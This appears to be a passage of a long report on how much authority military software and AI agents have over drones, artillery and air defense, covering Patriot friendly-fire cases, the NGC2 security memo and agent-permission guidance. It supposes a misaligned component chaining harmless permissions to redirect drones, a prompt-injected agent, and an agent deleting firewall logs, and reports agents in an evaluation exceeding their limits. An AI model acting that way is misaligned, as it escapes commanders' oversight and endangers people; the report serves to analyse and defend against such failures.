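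A headquarters could also have some officers judge a random sample of cases before they see the software's recommendation, and have others judge the same cases with the recommendation on the screen. If both groups choose the same targets, the software is mainly saving time. If the second group chooses whatever target is listed first, even when the headquarters has deliberately changed the order, the ranking is largely determining the decision.

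## What can software already order without a person approving each order?

Software can already fire some weapons without a person approving each shot. The US Patriot air-defense system and the Navy's Aegis combat system have had automatic modes since the 1980s. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), also lists the Phalanx gun, which defends ships at close range. Artillery software has been able to forward certain fire missions by itself since the 1990s. The Army is now testing a replacement. Where its accounts of the 2026 tests describe an approval step, a soldier either sends the mission or can stop it.

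In all of these cases, somebody turned on a mode or wrote a rule in advance, and the software then applies that decision to targets the person has never seen.

### Pointing one sensor at what another has found

A radar can watch the whole sky but often can't tell a drone from a large bird. A camera can tell them apart but sees only a narrow slice of the sky, so air-defense crews can let software point the camera at whatever the radar detects. Specialists call this method "tipping and cueing," and it also works between a satellite and a drone or between two satellites.

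SAGE, the US air-defense network of the late 1950s, automated its sensors before its weapons. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, describes the sequence in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). SAGE merged reports from many radars into tracks by itself and highlighted the defenses within range. Operators then ordered the intercept. SAGE began sending updates directly to the weapons only later.

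NASA extended the idea to satellites in the 2000s. Software aboard its Earth Observing-1 satellite searched new images for events such as volcanic eruptions and rescheduled the satellite to take more images of them. Detections by other satellites could also trigger a new image.

Lattice offers the same option for military drones, because a program that receives a radar detection can call the tasking function directly. Anduril's public documentation doesn't show which units allow this.

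Sensor orders are easy to delegate because they are frequent and a mistake usually does little harm. Suppose a radar produces 200 detections an hour that deserve a closer look, and an operator needs 20 seconds to approve each camera movement. Approving every movement would take about 67 minutes of operator time per hour. A wrong movement wastes a few seconds of camera time, and the operator can reverse it.

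Some sensor orders are harder to undo. Turning the camera back doesn't recover what happened on the road while it was pointing elsewhere. A satellite in low orbit passes over a place in minutes and may not return for hours. A drone burns fuel on the way, and another unit may have been relying on the drone. A headquarters might therefore let software turn cameras freely and move its own unit's drones, but require a person to approve a request for a satellite or another unit's drone.

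A component whose aims differed from its users' could exploit even these small freedoms. It could leave a road in the west unwatched for an hour by sending the drones to one harmless detection after another in the east. Each task would look routine in the log. A rule limiting how long any road can go unobserved would catch this better than checking each task.

### Drones and uncrewed aircraft

When an officer orders a drone to investigate a location, the drone's software may choose the turns, speeds and altitudes. The officer approves one task, and the software issues hundreds of smaller instructions that nobody reviews. Whether a drone acts "without approval" therefore depends partly on what counts as an order.

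Most drones in the field still rely heavily on people. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls the need for a continuous link to a human operator the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems. If jamming cuts the link, the operator can no longer steer the drone or send it a new task.

Many machines also can't receive tasks from another company's software. The Army recently had defense companies hack into each other's autonomous systems so that the machines could communicate, according to *US Army hackathon sets backdrop for an AUSA focused on autonomy* (Ceder, 2026). Better connections make the machines more useful but also let one faulty or hostile component reach more of them.

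Recent tests have given each person more aircraft to direct. In a March 2026 experiment, soldiers from the 1st Armored Division controlled three uncrewed aircraft, according to *CDF CFWE tackles DDIL, Interoperability to execute Fires*, published by DVIDS, the US military's media service. An Apache helicopter also launched a drone that connected directly to the Army's artillery center.

The Air Force has test-fired missiles from its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. Anduril's version fired a missile in July 2026 and General Atomics' version did so in November, both at digital targets over the Mojave Desert. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) doesn't explain who approved the launches or how much the aircraft did by themselves. The Air Force gave both companies production contracts in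 June and wants more than 150 of the jets before the end of the decade.

Spoken control of drone swarms is at an earlier stage. In January 2026, the Pentagon opened a prize contest for software that would turn voice commands into instructions for many drones at once.

A spoken order leaves many details to the software. If a captain says "watch the bridge until dark," the software has to choose the drones, their altitudes, when each one returns to recharge, and what to do if one finds a vehicle. It could display the resulting 40 tasks for approval, but checking them would take far longer than giving the order. If it displayed only "watching the bridge," the captain would be approving the tasks without seeing them.

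One approval can also cover an area and a period of time instead of a particular target. The Navy's CAPTOR mine, which entered service in 1979, was anchored in deep water and listened for enemy submarines. When it detected one, it released a torpedo without further human approval. Work considers the risk of a mistaken attack extremely low, because the mine ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were.

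The Pentagon was more cautious about a similar weapon for use over land. LOCAAS was a small flying munition that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers and attack any it recognized. Developers tested it successfully, but according to Work, Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they worried it might attack the wrong targets, especially in longer or wider searches. Land battlefields have farm trucks and school buses that move after the commander has approved the search.

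### AFATDS and the amber warning

Army and Marine artillery units have used the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS) since the 1990s, long before command software included language models. It uses written rules and calculations to match targets with guns, rockets and other weapons, and to send the missions to the units that will fire.

*Joint Targeting with the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS)* (Hughes, 1995) describes a hypothetical mission in which an intelligence source reports an enemy surface-to-surface missile. AFATDS checks the commander's list of priority targets and chooses a weapon. The planned shot would cross an air corridor, so the software displays an amber warning on the operator's screen.

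The operator presses "OK," which sends a message to the Army's liaison team at the air operations center. A handshake icon appears on that team's display, and somebody there approves or denies the request. If the team approves, AFATDS sends the mission to the firing unit.

Two people have now approved the mission for different reasons. The operator at corps headquarters agreed to seek clearance, and the liaison team confirmed that the airspace was safe. According to Hughes, planners intended the finished system to need no operator at corps headquarters, but he doesn't suggest removing the airspace check.

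AFATDS could also work without a person when speed mattered most. In *AFATDS* (1996), Boutelle, the program's manager, and Filak, a contractor, describe it matching weapons to targets such as Scud missiles "in seconds and without human intervention." The artillery would have attacked the launcher on the ground, since it couldn't shoot down a missile in flight, and a crew would still have had to fire the rockets. Boutelle had an interest in promoting AFATDS, and the article describes what the system could do rather than its use in combat.

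### How a commander approves an order in advance

AFATDS operators could set the points and conditions at which the software had to stop for a person. As Boutelle and Filak explain, a commander could approve every mission personally or let missions that met certain criteria go forward automatically. The software compared each mission with the commander's priorities, restrictions on where units could fire, and limits on ammunition use.

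Suppose a commander goes to bed after approving this rule: send the mission automatically if the target is a missile launcher, the report is less than five minutes old, the rocket's path crosses no air corridor, and the battery has at least 12 rockets left.

At 2:10 a.m., a report of a launcher meets all four conditions, and the battery receives the order within seconds. At 2:40, the software finds another launcher, but the rocket would cross an air corridor, so it stops and wakes the duty officer. At 3:00, it receives a report of a third launcher, but a detector has mislabeled a fuel truck. The report meets all four conditions, so the software sends the order.

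The rule can test only what is in the data, so a wrong label, time stamp or air corridor can trigger an order or stop one. The commander may have expected two or three launchers that night, but if a faulty detector reports 30, the same approval covers them all until the battery is down to its last 11 rockets.

Commanders could add a cap, such as three missions an hour, and an expiry time, so that Monday's rule doesn't apply on Thursday after friendly units have moved. They could also require two independent sensors to report the launcher. These conditions make the automatic orders safer, but each one stops some attacks the commander would have wanted.

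Work classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous if a person chooses the target before activating it, and as autonomous if the weapon selects the target after a person activates it. The case of the sleeping commander does not fit neatly into either category. A rocket from the battery flies to coordinates it has been given, so it is no more autonomous than any other rocket, but no person picked that launcher.

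### Aegis and Patriot in automatic mode

The case for automatic fire is strongest in missile defense because a person may not have time to approve each shot. If eight missiles appear 30 kilometers from a ship and fly toward it at 300 meters a second, the crew has 100 seconds to respond, or about 12 seconds per missile, and the interceptors need part of that time to fly.

Aegis connects a warship's radar, computers and weapons, and first went to sea on the cruiser *Ticonderoga* in 1983. NAVSEA, the Navy command that buys it, describes rapid reaction and automation that "minimizes operator dependency" as core to the system. Work classifies both Aegis and Patriot as human-supervised autonomous systems. Their automatic modes can select and engage targets during raids too large for people to handle, and the crew can override these modes.

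Keeping the decision with people doesn't always prevent mistakes. In 1988, the crew of the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. This happened because simultaneous threats from aircraft and gunboats overloaded the commanders, according to Work, who thinks better automation for combining the data might have prevented it. Such automation would help people identify the aircraft, and they could still decide whether to fire.

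The Army's Patriot batteries fire missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, explains what a battery does in each of its two modes if the crew does nothing. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders improvised a third arrangement by keeping the launchers on standby.

| Patriot setting | If the crew does nothing | What a person can do |
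|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | The battery does not fire | Authorize an engagement |
| Automatic, launchers ready | The battery fires | Halt the engagement, or abort the missile in flight |
| Automatic, launchers on standby | The battery does not fire | Return a launcher to ready, which lets the battery fire |

Engineers adapted the logic for Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything coming toward Safeguard in a nuclear war would have been a threat, but Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. Hawley's early studies supported the view that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army, in its first guidance, told crews not to use it.

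That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles because the process was too fast and complex for a person to direct each step. Hawley says the Army was overconfident in the automatic mode after the war. He warned colleagues about this in 1992 and "got nowhere."

### The Tornado and the F/A-18

On the night of March 22, 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. As the plane began its descent, the Patriot software had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery sent the plane an electronic identification challenge, which equipment on friendly aircraft answers automatically, but got no reply.

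The crew then fired in self-defense. They had about a minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

After this, commanders wanted an extra approval step before any launch. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but used a switch designed for another purpose to put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

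Less than two weeks later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley explains that the officer only wanted to prepare, but had either forgotten or never known that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Its missile used its own radar to look for a ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot.

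The order was addressed to people and concerned the state of their equipment, but the software's settings turned it into a command to fire. An approval step works only if the person approving knows what will happen when they press the button.

### What the inquiries found

US Central Command concluded that Patriot had misidentified the Tornado because the plane's identification equipment had failed. The Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry also found a fault in the plane's equipment and agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules, but it blamed the rules as well.

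The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because it covered models from all over the world. The British board thought it should have been limited to missiles Iraq had. The battery also lacked the codes for one of the identification signals that all coalition aircraft used, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. A better-informed crew would have been more likely to recognize the Tornado.

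The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, considered Patriot's missile defense across the whole war a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The board also found three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents: poor identification equipment, weak links between air-defense systems, and an operating method that was "largely automatic" and suited to much heavier missile attacks.

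Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in those 30 days, and Patriot mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft, or roughly one for every 20,000 sorties. Those two shootdowns were still 18 percent of Patriot's 11 engagements, because there were only nine real missiles to engage. A rule that works well when most objects in the sky are enemy missiles can be dangerous when nearly all are friendly planes, even if the software is equally accurate in both cases.

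Training had made this harder for the crews to notice. According to an Army briefing quoted in GovExec's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied." The general who ran the Army's air-defense center asked Hawley's organization how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

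The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. Hawley agrees that the automatic mode gave them too few chances to intervene, but he doubts that people can reliably supervise such a system. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The Army later added oversight to Patriot's chain of decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications, although Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not lengthened the training much.

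Requiring approval for every shot carried its own risk. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorization, even in self-defense. A ballistic missile often arrives before a unit can get that authorization, so the order effectively ended Patriot's role in the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the restriction was never tested against one. Hawley reported similar restrictions still in force 14 years later.

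### AXS, the successor to AFATDS

The Army is replacing AFATDS with the Artillery Execution Suite, or AXS, an application in NGC2. AXS is meant to speed up a process with many human checks. Breaking Defense's *In NGC2 first, Army uses beta artillery data tool in howitzer strike* describes how target data usually reach a howitzer. One staff cell vets the target, another chooses the type of weapon and clears the airspace, and a third picks the artillery unit. The target data then go to the cell that directs the guns.

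In May 2025, at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, AXS sent its first fire mission to a real HIMARS truck-mounted rocket launcher. The U.S. Army describes the mission as "dry", meaning that soldiers practiced the steps without launching a rocket. The mission began in a separate targeting program and passed through AFATDS before it reached AXS. The test showed that AXS could deliver a mission to a launcher, which only AFATDS could do before, but it didn't test whether software could choose the target or approve the attack.

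The 4th Infantry Division first used AXS to fire a howitzer on September 15, 2025. The test was deliberately narrow, and the software did not have several weapons to choose from. Two days later, at a live-fire demonstration, the division invited a Vietnam veteran to pull the cord that fires the gun, according to the U.S. Army's *From Vietnam to the future*.

The division then added more connections. In February 2026, an Army howitzer fired at a target that the Marine Corps had supplied, using Marine data (Breaking Defense's *Army and Marine Corps successfully shared fire mission data at recent exercise*, 2026). In Hawaii's 25th Infantry Division, which tested a parallel version of NGC2, a sergeant major said data now went "machine to machine" so that soldiers could concentrate on decisions instead of typing (U.S. Army's *Two divisions team up to transform the Army*). The Washington Times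 (2025) reported in December that AXS could not yet calculate every type of mission the division needed.

### Who approved the fire missions in May 2026?

The clearest evidence comes from Ivy Mass, the 4th Infantry Division's exercise in Colorado in May 2026. A battalion there fired a Paladin, a tracked armored howitzer, in what its operations officer called the first live mission from "sensor" to "shooter" with AXS (Cheesman-Miles (2026), in *Four Decades of Thunder*). "Sensor" to "shooter" describes how the data traveled, and a person may still have given approval along the way.

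*Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026), another Army account of the exercise, reports that a person issued the order. The system's algorithms published data from forward observers' devices to the shared picture and to AXS, and a fire support officer then used this information to send the mission to the guns.

The Colorado National Guard used an AI-powered targeting system with its HIMARS launchers. The system matched targets much faster than people could and produced what Pugh (2026), in *Colorado National Guard integrates rocket launchers into active-duty targeting network*, calls an automated digital fire mission. Soldiers moved into "a supervisory role" and kept the final authority to approve or cancel the mission.

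The words "approve or cancel" don't make clear whether the mission needed a soldier's approval to go ahead. If it did, the software had permission to task after confirmation. If the mission would have gone ahead unless a soldier canceled it, the software could task automatically, much like a Patriot battery in automatic mode. The difference would matter most when the soldier was busy, asleep or cut off by jamming.

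### The plan for an "autonomous" chain

The division planned a larger test for July 2026, at an exercise in the California desert called Project Convergence Capstone 6. Capt. Nicole Drago, a fire control officer, said AXS would let her team test a "sensor-to-shooter offensive digital kill chain." A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

It is less clear whether the Army planned to make that chain autonomous. A trade article, *U.S. Army 4th Infantry Division tests next-generation command systems* (Chomsky), includes a quote with the phrase "autonomous sensor-to-shooter." The division's own release, *4ID Forges the Future of War* (Jackson, 2026), has the same quote without the word "autonomous." The Army may have removed the word from an earlier version, or somebody may have added it later.

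The published results don't describe an autonomous chain. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), by a reporter who spent four days at the exercise, covers equipment faults and the tools soldiers found useful, such as live location tracking. *Soldiers employ NGC2 during Project Convergence Capstone 6* (Lee, 2026), an Army account written during the exercise, emphasizes a shared picture and faster decisions by commanders. The U.S. Army's summary says NGC2 let soldiers and systems attack more targets in less time, but gives no figures.

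Ellis, the division's commander, said seeing where his own soldiers and the enemy were "really worked" and helped the division fire and maneuver faster. Gen. Christopher LaNeve, the Army's vice chief of staff, said the software "does not replace what a commander has always had to do" (Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026)).

There is no public evidence that AXS has taken a target from a sensor to a gun without a person approving the mission. The division may have tested this without publicizing it, since soldiers tried more than 90 technologies in the desert.

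In 2025, Maj. Gen. Frank Lozano, who oversaw Army missile purchases, also said that "AI-enabled fire control" and minimal staffing in some engagement centers would be key to future air defense and long-range fires. He was describing what he wanted, not equipment already in use. Defense One pointed out that it is hard to bring human decision-makers up to speed after they have relied on AI to watch the battlefield, which is the problem the Patriot crews had in 2003.

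Lockheed Martin has tested a HIMARS launcher with nobody aboard, and the Army has a project for an autonomous launcher, according to Axios. Without a crew to question the order, the soldier who can approve or cancel the mission may be the last person to see it before the rocket launches.

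## Do the limits on permissions hold in practice?

A soldier who must approve each launch from an uncrewed HIMARS can stop a mistaken order only if every order goes through that soldier. An administrator can set up the software this way at first, but over the following months a component may become able to do more than its permission label suggests, often because somebody made a sensible change for an unrelated reason.

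### Inherited rights

Many agents run under the account of whoever is using them and have that user's permissions. Suppose an engineer builds an assistant that summarizes target files and can also change a target's status without asking for confirmation. She tests it from the account of a lieutenant who isn't allowed to approve targets. The software blocks those changes, so she registers the assistant as a summarizing tool. When an officer with engagement authority later opens it, the assistant can approve targets, even though nobody has altered it.

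People also accumulate permissions as they change jobs. An officer who moves from the supply section to the targeting cell may keep the supply permissions, and an assistant that uses the officer's account gets both sets.

The fullest government guidance on such problems is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The agencies warn that agents can inherit roles nobody meant to give them. They also warn about software that checks an agent's permissions only at startup. With such software, a running agent could still move drones after an administrator had withdrawn its right to do so.

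### Two harmless permissions that move a drone

Components also gain tools one at a time, and an administrator who reviews each new tool separately doesn't check how it works in combination with the others. An agent with ten tools has 45 possible pairs. Most are harmless, but a few may be harmful.

Suppose a headquarters has a standing rule that sends the nearest free drone to look at any vehicle labeled "suspicious" inside a watch area around a bridge. One software component combines radar and video, so it has permission to relabel vehicles. Later, an administrator also lets it adjust the edges of watch areas, which saves staff from redrawing them whenever troops move. Neither permission lets the component send an order.

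The component can now label a farm truck ten kilometers away "suspicious" and extend the watch area to cover it. The rule then sends the drone from the bridge to the truck. By repeating these two edits, the component can send the drone to any vehicle within range. The log lists the rule as the source of each task and shows only the new label and boundary under the component's name.

Artillery rules have the same weakness. A component able to both label vehicles and edit air corridors could make almost any truck fit the sleeping commander's rule, if the battery had enough rockets.

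An inspector can find these combinations by working backward from the tasking function, listing every rule that can create a task, then the data each rule reads, then the components that can change those data. In the bridge example, this search finds the label, the boundary and the one component that controls both. Someone would have to repeat the search whenever the headquarters added a rule or a tool.

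### The confused deputy

A component can also use another component's rights by requesting an action from it. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by the software architect Norm Hardy, gave this problem its name. It tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into a form the computer can run. The compiler belonged to Tymshare, which sold time on its computers.

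At Tymshare, users of a compiler could name a file for its debugging notes. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it the right to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user, who couldn't have changed the billing file directly, named it as the place for the debugging notes, and the compiler wrote over the records.

Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had two sets of rights, its own and the user's, and no way to indicate which it was using.

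Limits on permissions can fail even when no component exceeds its own permissions. For example, an agent might manage a division's drones. A clerk in one battalion has no right to task them, and neither does the clerk's AI assistant. But the assistant can message the agent to request new images of a crossroads "for the commander's update." The agent, which has the right to move drones, handles the request as routine and sends one to the crossroads.

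Language models make the problem worse because they can treat text they are reading as instructions. Security specialists call the deliberate use of this weakness prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a phishing email that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware. An enemy could try the same thing with a document left behind for US troops to find. If the agent that summarized the document also had permission to request drones, the enemy could use that permission through the agent.

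Tymshare could not fix the problem with a simple check. Its programmers could have told the compiler never to write to the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and some users had good reasons to write to that directory. The rules for opening a file eventually needed 14 "ands" and "ors." The programmers then let the compiler choose between its own rights and the user's, but some applications soon needed more than two sets of rights.

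Hardy's solution was a "capability," a token that identifies one thing and grants the right to use it. The clerk's assistant would have to attach a capability for a particular drone, and the division's agent would use that capability instead of its own wider rights. The clerk has no token for the drone, so it would stay where it was. Capabilities would not help if an officer with the token asked for the wrong crossroads because of a false label on the map.

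### Approval steps that slow people down

People sometimes remove a safeguard because it gets in their way. An early version of NGC2's tablet software made soldiers repeatedly enter long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders pushed the vendors to redesign it so that soldiers could log in once while other security controls ran in the background, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). The change was reasonable, since a soldier who can't log in may have no map. But a single login also gives other people or programs more time to use the soldier's session.

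An approval step for an AI component can disappear in the same way. Suppose that during a three-day exercise, a division's staff approve 900 drone movements and reject none. The operations officer sets movements to automatic, which saves the staff several hours. Two months later, the division receives drones that carry explosives and attack by flying into a target. If the setting applies to movements by all drones, it also applies to these, and whether an attack still needs approval may depend only on how the new drones' software distinguishes an attack from a movement.

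The officer's evidence for the original change was good, but it came from unarmed drones. Permissions would be safer if the software reset them to manual approval whenever the unit added a new type of drone or task.

### The Army's memo on NGC2

In an internal memo dated September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, found that the NGC2 prototype had hardly any internal limits. "We cannot control who sees what," Chiulli wrote. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, a Reuters story, reports that any authorized user could reach all of the applications and data, regardless of clearance or need, and that the system kept no log of what users did.

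According to dev.ua, the prototype lacked role-based access control, the usual way of giving people rights according to their jobs. Under such a system, a supply clerk gets the supply application but not the artillery one.

Outside companies' applications added to the risk. Some were running on the platform without an Army security assessment. One had 25 serious vulnerabilities in its code, and three more each had over 200 that the Army still needed to assess. Chiulli concluded that an enemy might gain lasting, undetected access, and that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk." *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) quotes another line from the memo about an apparent "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight."

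Chiulli was writing about human users, but a program logged in through a soldier's account would presumably have had the same access. An AI component meant only to read the map could then also have opened the artillery application. That application may have had its own approval steps, but without logs, investigators would have struggled to find out what the component had tried to do.

### How the Army and the companies replied

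The memo became public about a month later. Anduril called it "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns during normal development. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the review had helped the Army sort and mitigate the vulnerabilities. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the prototype as a whole gave every user access to everything.

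Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, gave the most specific explanation, saying that the company had since turned on features that Lattice already had but that were not part of the initial prototype, according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time*. He also accused the people behind the leak of bad faith. His account makes a quick fix believable, because turning on existing controls takes much less time than building them. It also supports the memo's main finding, because it means the initial prototype ran without those controls.

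The 4th Infantry Division used the prototype to fire a howitzer on September 15, ten days after the date of the memo. Army officials said their measures allowed the exercise to go ahead without delay, but they did not publish a test showing which permissions were working by that day.

Mike Obadal, the Army's under secretary, said that Chiulli's concerns called for a conversation with the right people and that writing a memo was "not how we're going to do business." A conversation may well get a fault fixed sooner, but it leaves less of a record for the next official, and outsiders would probably never have learned about these faults without the memo.

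### NGC2's security since the memo

The Army describes a much stricter process today. Joe Welch, who oversees its command-and-control modernization, told Axios that every application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it in operations. Army Cyber Command has also assessed NGC2's defenses during testing. In one recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behavior in an application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether an attacker had compromised it.

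The quarantine is good evidence that somebody is now watching the applications. It would be less useful against the component in the bridge example, which would only be doing its daily work of editing labels and boundaries. Scanning an application's code would not reveal the danger, which comes from a combination of permissions and a rule, because the code may have no fault.

There is little outside evidence on whether the limits hold. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit of the Army's battlefield networks published in August, focuses on schedule and cost. It mentions an Army evaluation of an NGC2 test in January and February 2026, which listed a review of system vulnerabilities among the subjects for later tests. The Army's own testers therefore still had security work to do several months after the Army and Anduril said they had dealt with the memo's concerns. That is normal for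 new software, but it means the public has to rely on the Army and its suppliers for the claim that role-based limits now work.

The system is growing, and by August 2026 it included more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, which makes at least 780 possible pairs of applications. Ceder reported that in October the Army awarded another $93.6 million to the nine companies building applications for it. Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline* reports that Lattice and Palantir's Foundry will provide the common data layer for the whole Army. A mistake in the standard settings could therefore spread to many units.

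The Army tentatively plans to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told senators in May that even five years was too slow for the divisions and that he wanted two or three. A faster schedule would get useful software to soldiers sooner but leave less time to check each unit's permissions before moving on to the next unit.

### Too many agents to govern?

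Staff can now build agents themselves, which makes it harder to know how many there are. In June 2026, a Pentagon intelligence security official who was not directly involved in the Agent Network described great enthusiasm for letting people "build their own agents." The official also said that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* paraphrases the official as saying that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

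This is one unnamed official's view, but arithmetic supports it. If one in 50 of the more than 100,000 MSS users built an agent, spending two hours reviewing each one would take over 4,000 hours, or about two years of work for one person. Any new tool, rule or model could make part of that review out of date. A headquarters could make the job manageable by reviewing only agents that can write to the shared picture or reach a tasking function, if it could reliably identify them.

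Agents may also break rules that administrators have set correctly. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation exceeded the limits set for them, according to an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, summarized in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

The government's own security agencies advise caution. The Australian-led guidance recommends using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks." The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, helped write it. The guidance came out on May 1, 2026, according to the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), and the Pentagon launched the Agent Network the following month. The guidance is general, and the Pentagon could argue that an agent that only prepares options for a commander carries less risk than one that acts, but it is hard to describe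 targeting as non-sensitive.

More detailed US guidance is still being prepared. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked the public how organizations should identify agents and control what they do. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft received more than 600 formal responses. NIST has released a summary of the comments and is still collecting more, according to the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE). It plans to produce a practical guide with worked examples, but for ordinary organizations rather than for command software.

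### Least privilege

The agencies' first recommendation is least privilege, giving each component only the rights its job requires. In the bridge example, the component would keep the right to label vehicles, and a person or another program would adjust the watch area. This would be slightly less convenient for the headquarters, but the component could no longer steer the drone.

Permission limits work best for a component with a fixed job. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can apply them to an agent whose actions are hard to predict at deployment. An agent is useful partly because it works out the steps for itself. If an administrator grants too few rights, the agent may stop halfway through a plan during a battle. Commanders who have seen that happen will probably ask for wider rights next time.

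Some permissions are both necessary and dangerous. An image detector has to write labels to do its job, so least privilege can't prevent it from labeling a bus as a missile launcher.

Read permissions have a similar problem. A clerk may be allowed to see each of 40 ammunition records, but their total shows which day the division will run out of shells. An agent can add up the records in a moment. Booth and colleagues ask how the software should decide whether a user may see the combined answer, and they leave the question open.

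### Separate accounts for machines

The agencies also want each agent to have its own identity and cryptographic keys. They want a register of approved agents as well, and the network should refuse any agent not on it. A separate identity lets investigators tell an officer's actions from those of the officer's AI assistant, and it lets an administrator shut off the assistant without locking out the officer. Organizations lose these benefits if several agents share a key or someone steals one.

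Separate accounts solve the problem of inherited rights but can create confused deputies, which are programs that can be led to use their own rights on behalf of users who lack them. The clerk has no right to move drones, so the division's drone agent could not move one for the clerk if it used the clerk's account, but it can if it has its own account with wide rights.

A headquarters could avoid both problems by requiring both the agent and the person who requested an action to have permission for it. The summarizing assistant could not approve a target, even for an officer with engagement authority, because the assistant would lack permission. The drone agent could not move a drone for the clerk, because the clerk would lack permission.

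This requires the software to keep a record of who made the original request. If the clerk's assistant sends a request to a planning agent, which then sends one to the drone agent, the drone agent may receive only the planning agent's name. Agents that continuously scan for targets, like those in the Agent Network, may also start work without a request. The headquarters would then have to name a person whose rights limit the agent, and that person might be asleep when the agent acts.

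### Logs

Good logs would have resolved one of Chiulli's main complaints. The agencies recommend recording each agent's tool calls, decisions and changes of permission, and keeping the records where agents can't alter them. In one of their hypothetical cases, an insider tells a software-update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent has broad rights to change files, so it does both. The agencies would require a person to approve any request to delete a log.

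A complete log can still mislead investigators. If someone tricks an approved agent into moving a drone (a "confused deputy" attack), the log shows the agent using a right it has. The agencies also warn that agents produce very long, repetitive records, in which investigators may struggle to find the relevant entry. The record of a single event may also be split across several agents.

Logs also arrive too late to stop some actions. They can help a headquarters recall a drone from the wrong road, but not a rocket after launch.

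### Expiring rights

Permissions that expire reduce the harm from forgotten settings. The agencies recommend issuing credentials for a single job and withdrawing them when it ends. If the operations officer's automatic setting for drones had expired with the three-day exercise, it would not have covered the explosive drones two months later.

An expiry time on a permission doesn't limit how much an agent can do before then. An agent allowed to send fire missions for ten minutes could send many in the first few seconds unless the permission also had a cap, like the one suggested for the sleeping commander's rule.

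The agencies go further and recommend checking every request with a central service that holds the current rules. This would stop an agent from relying on an approval that someone had already withdrawn. But the Army is building NGC2 for places where the enemy jams radios and connections come and go (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). Even in the July 2026 desert test, some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the platform because of connection problems.

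When a battery loses contact with the central service, its software can either refuse every request that needs a permission check or keep using the last permissions it received. Refusing might leave the soldiers without help while they are under attack, but the old permissions may include some that headquarters has since withdrawn. Someone has to choose between these options before the connection fails, and the right choice is probably different for turning a camera than for firing a rocket.

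## What do directives, laws and contracts require for each permission?

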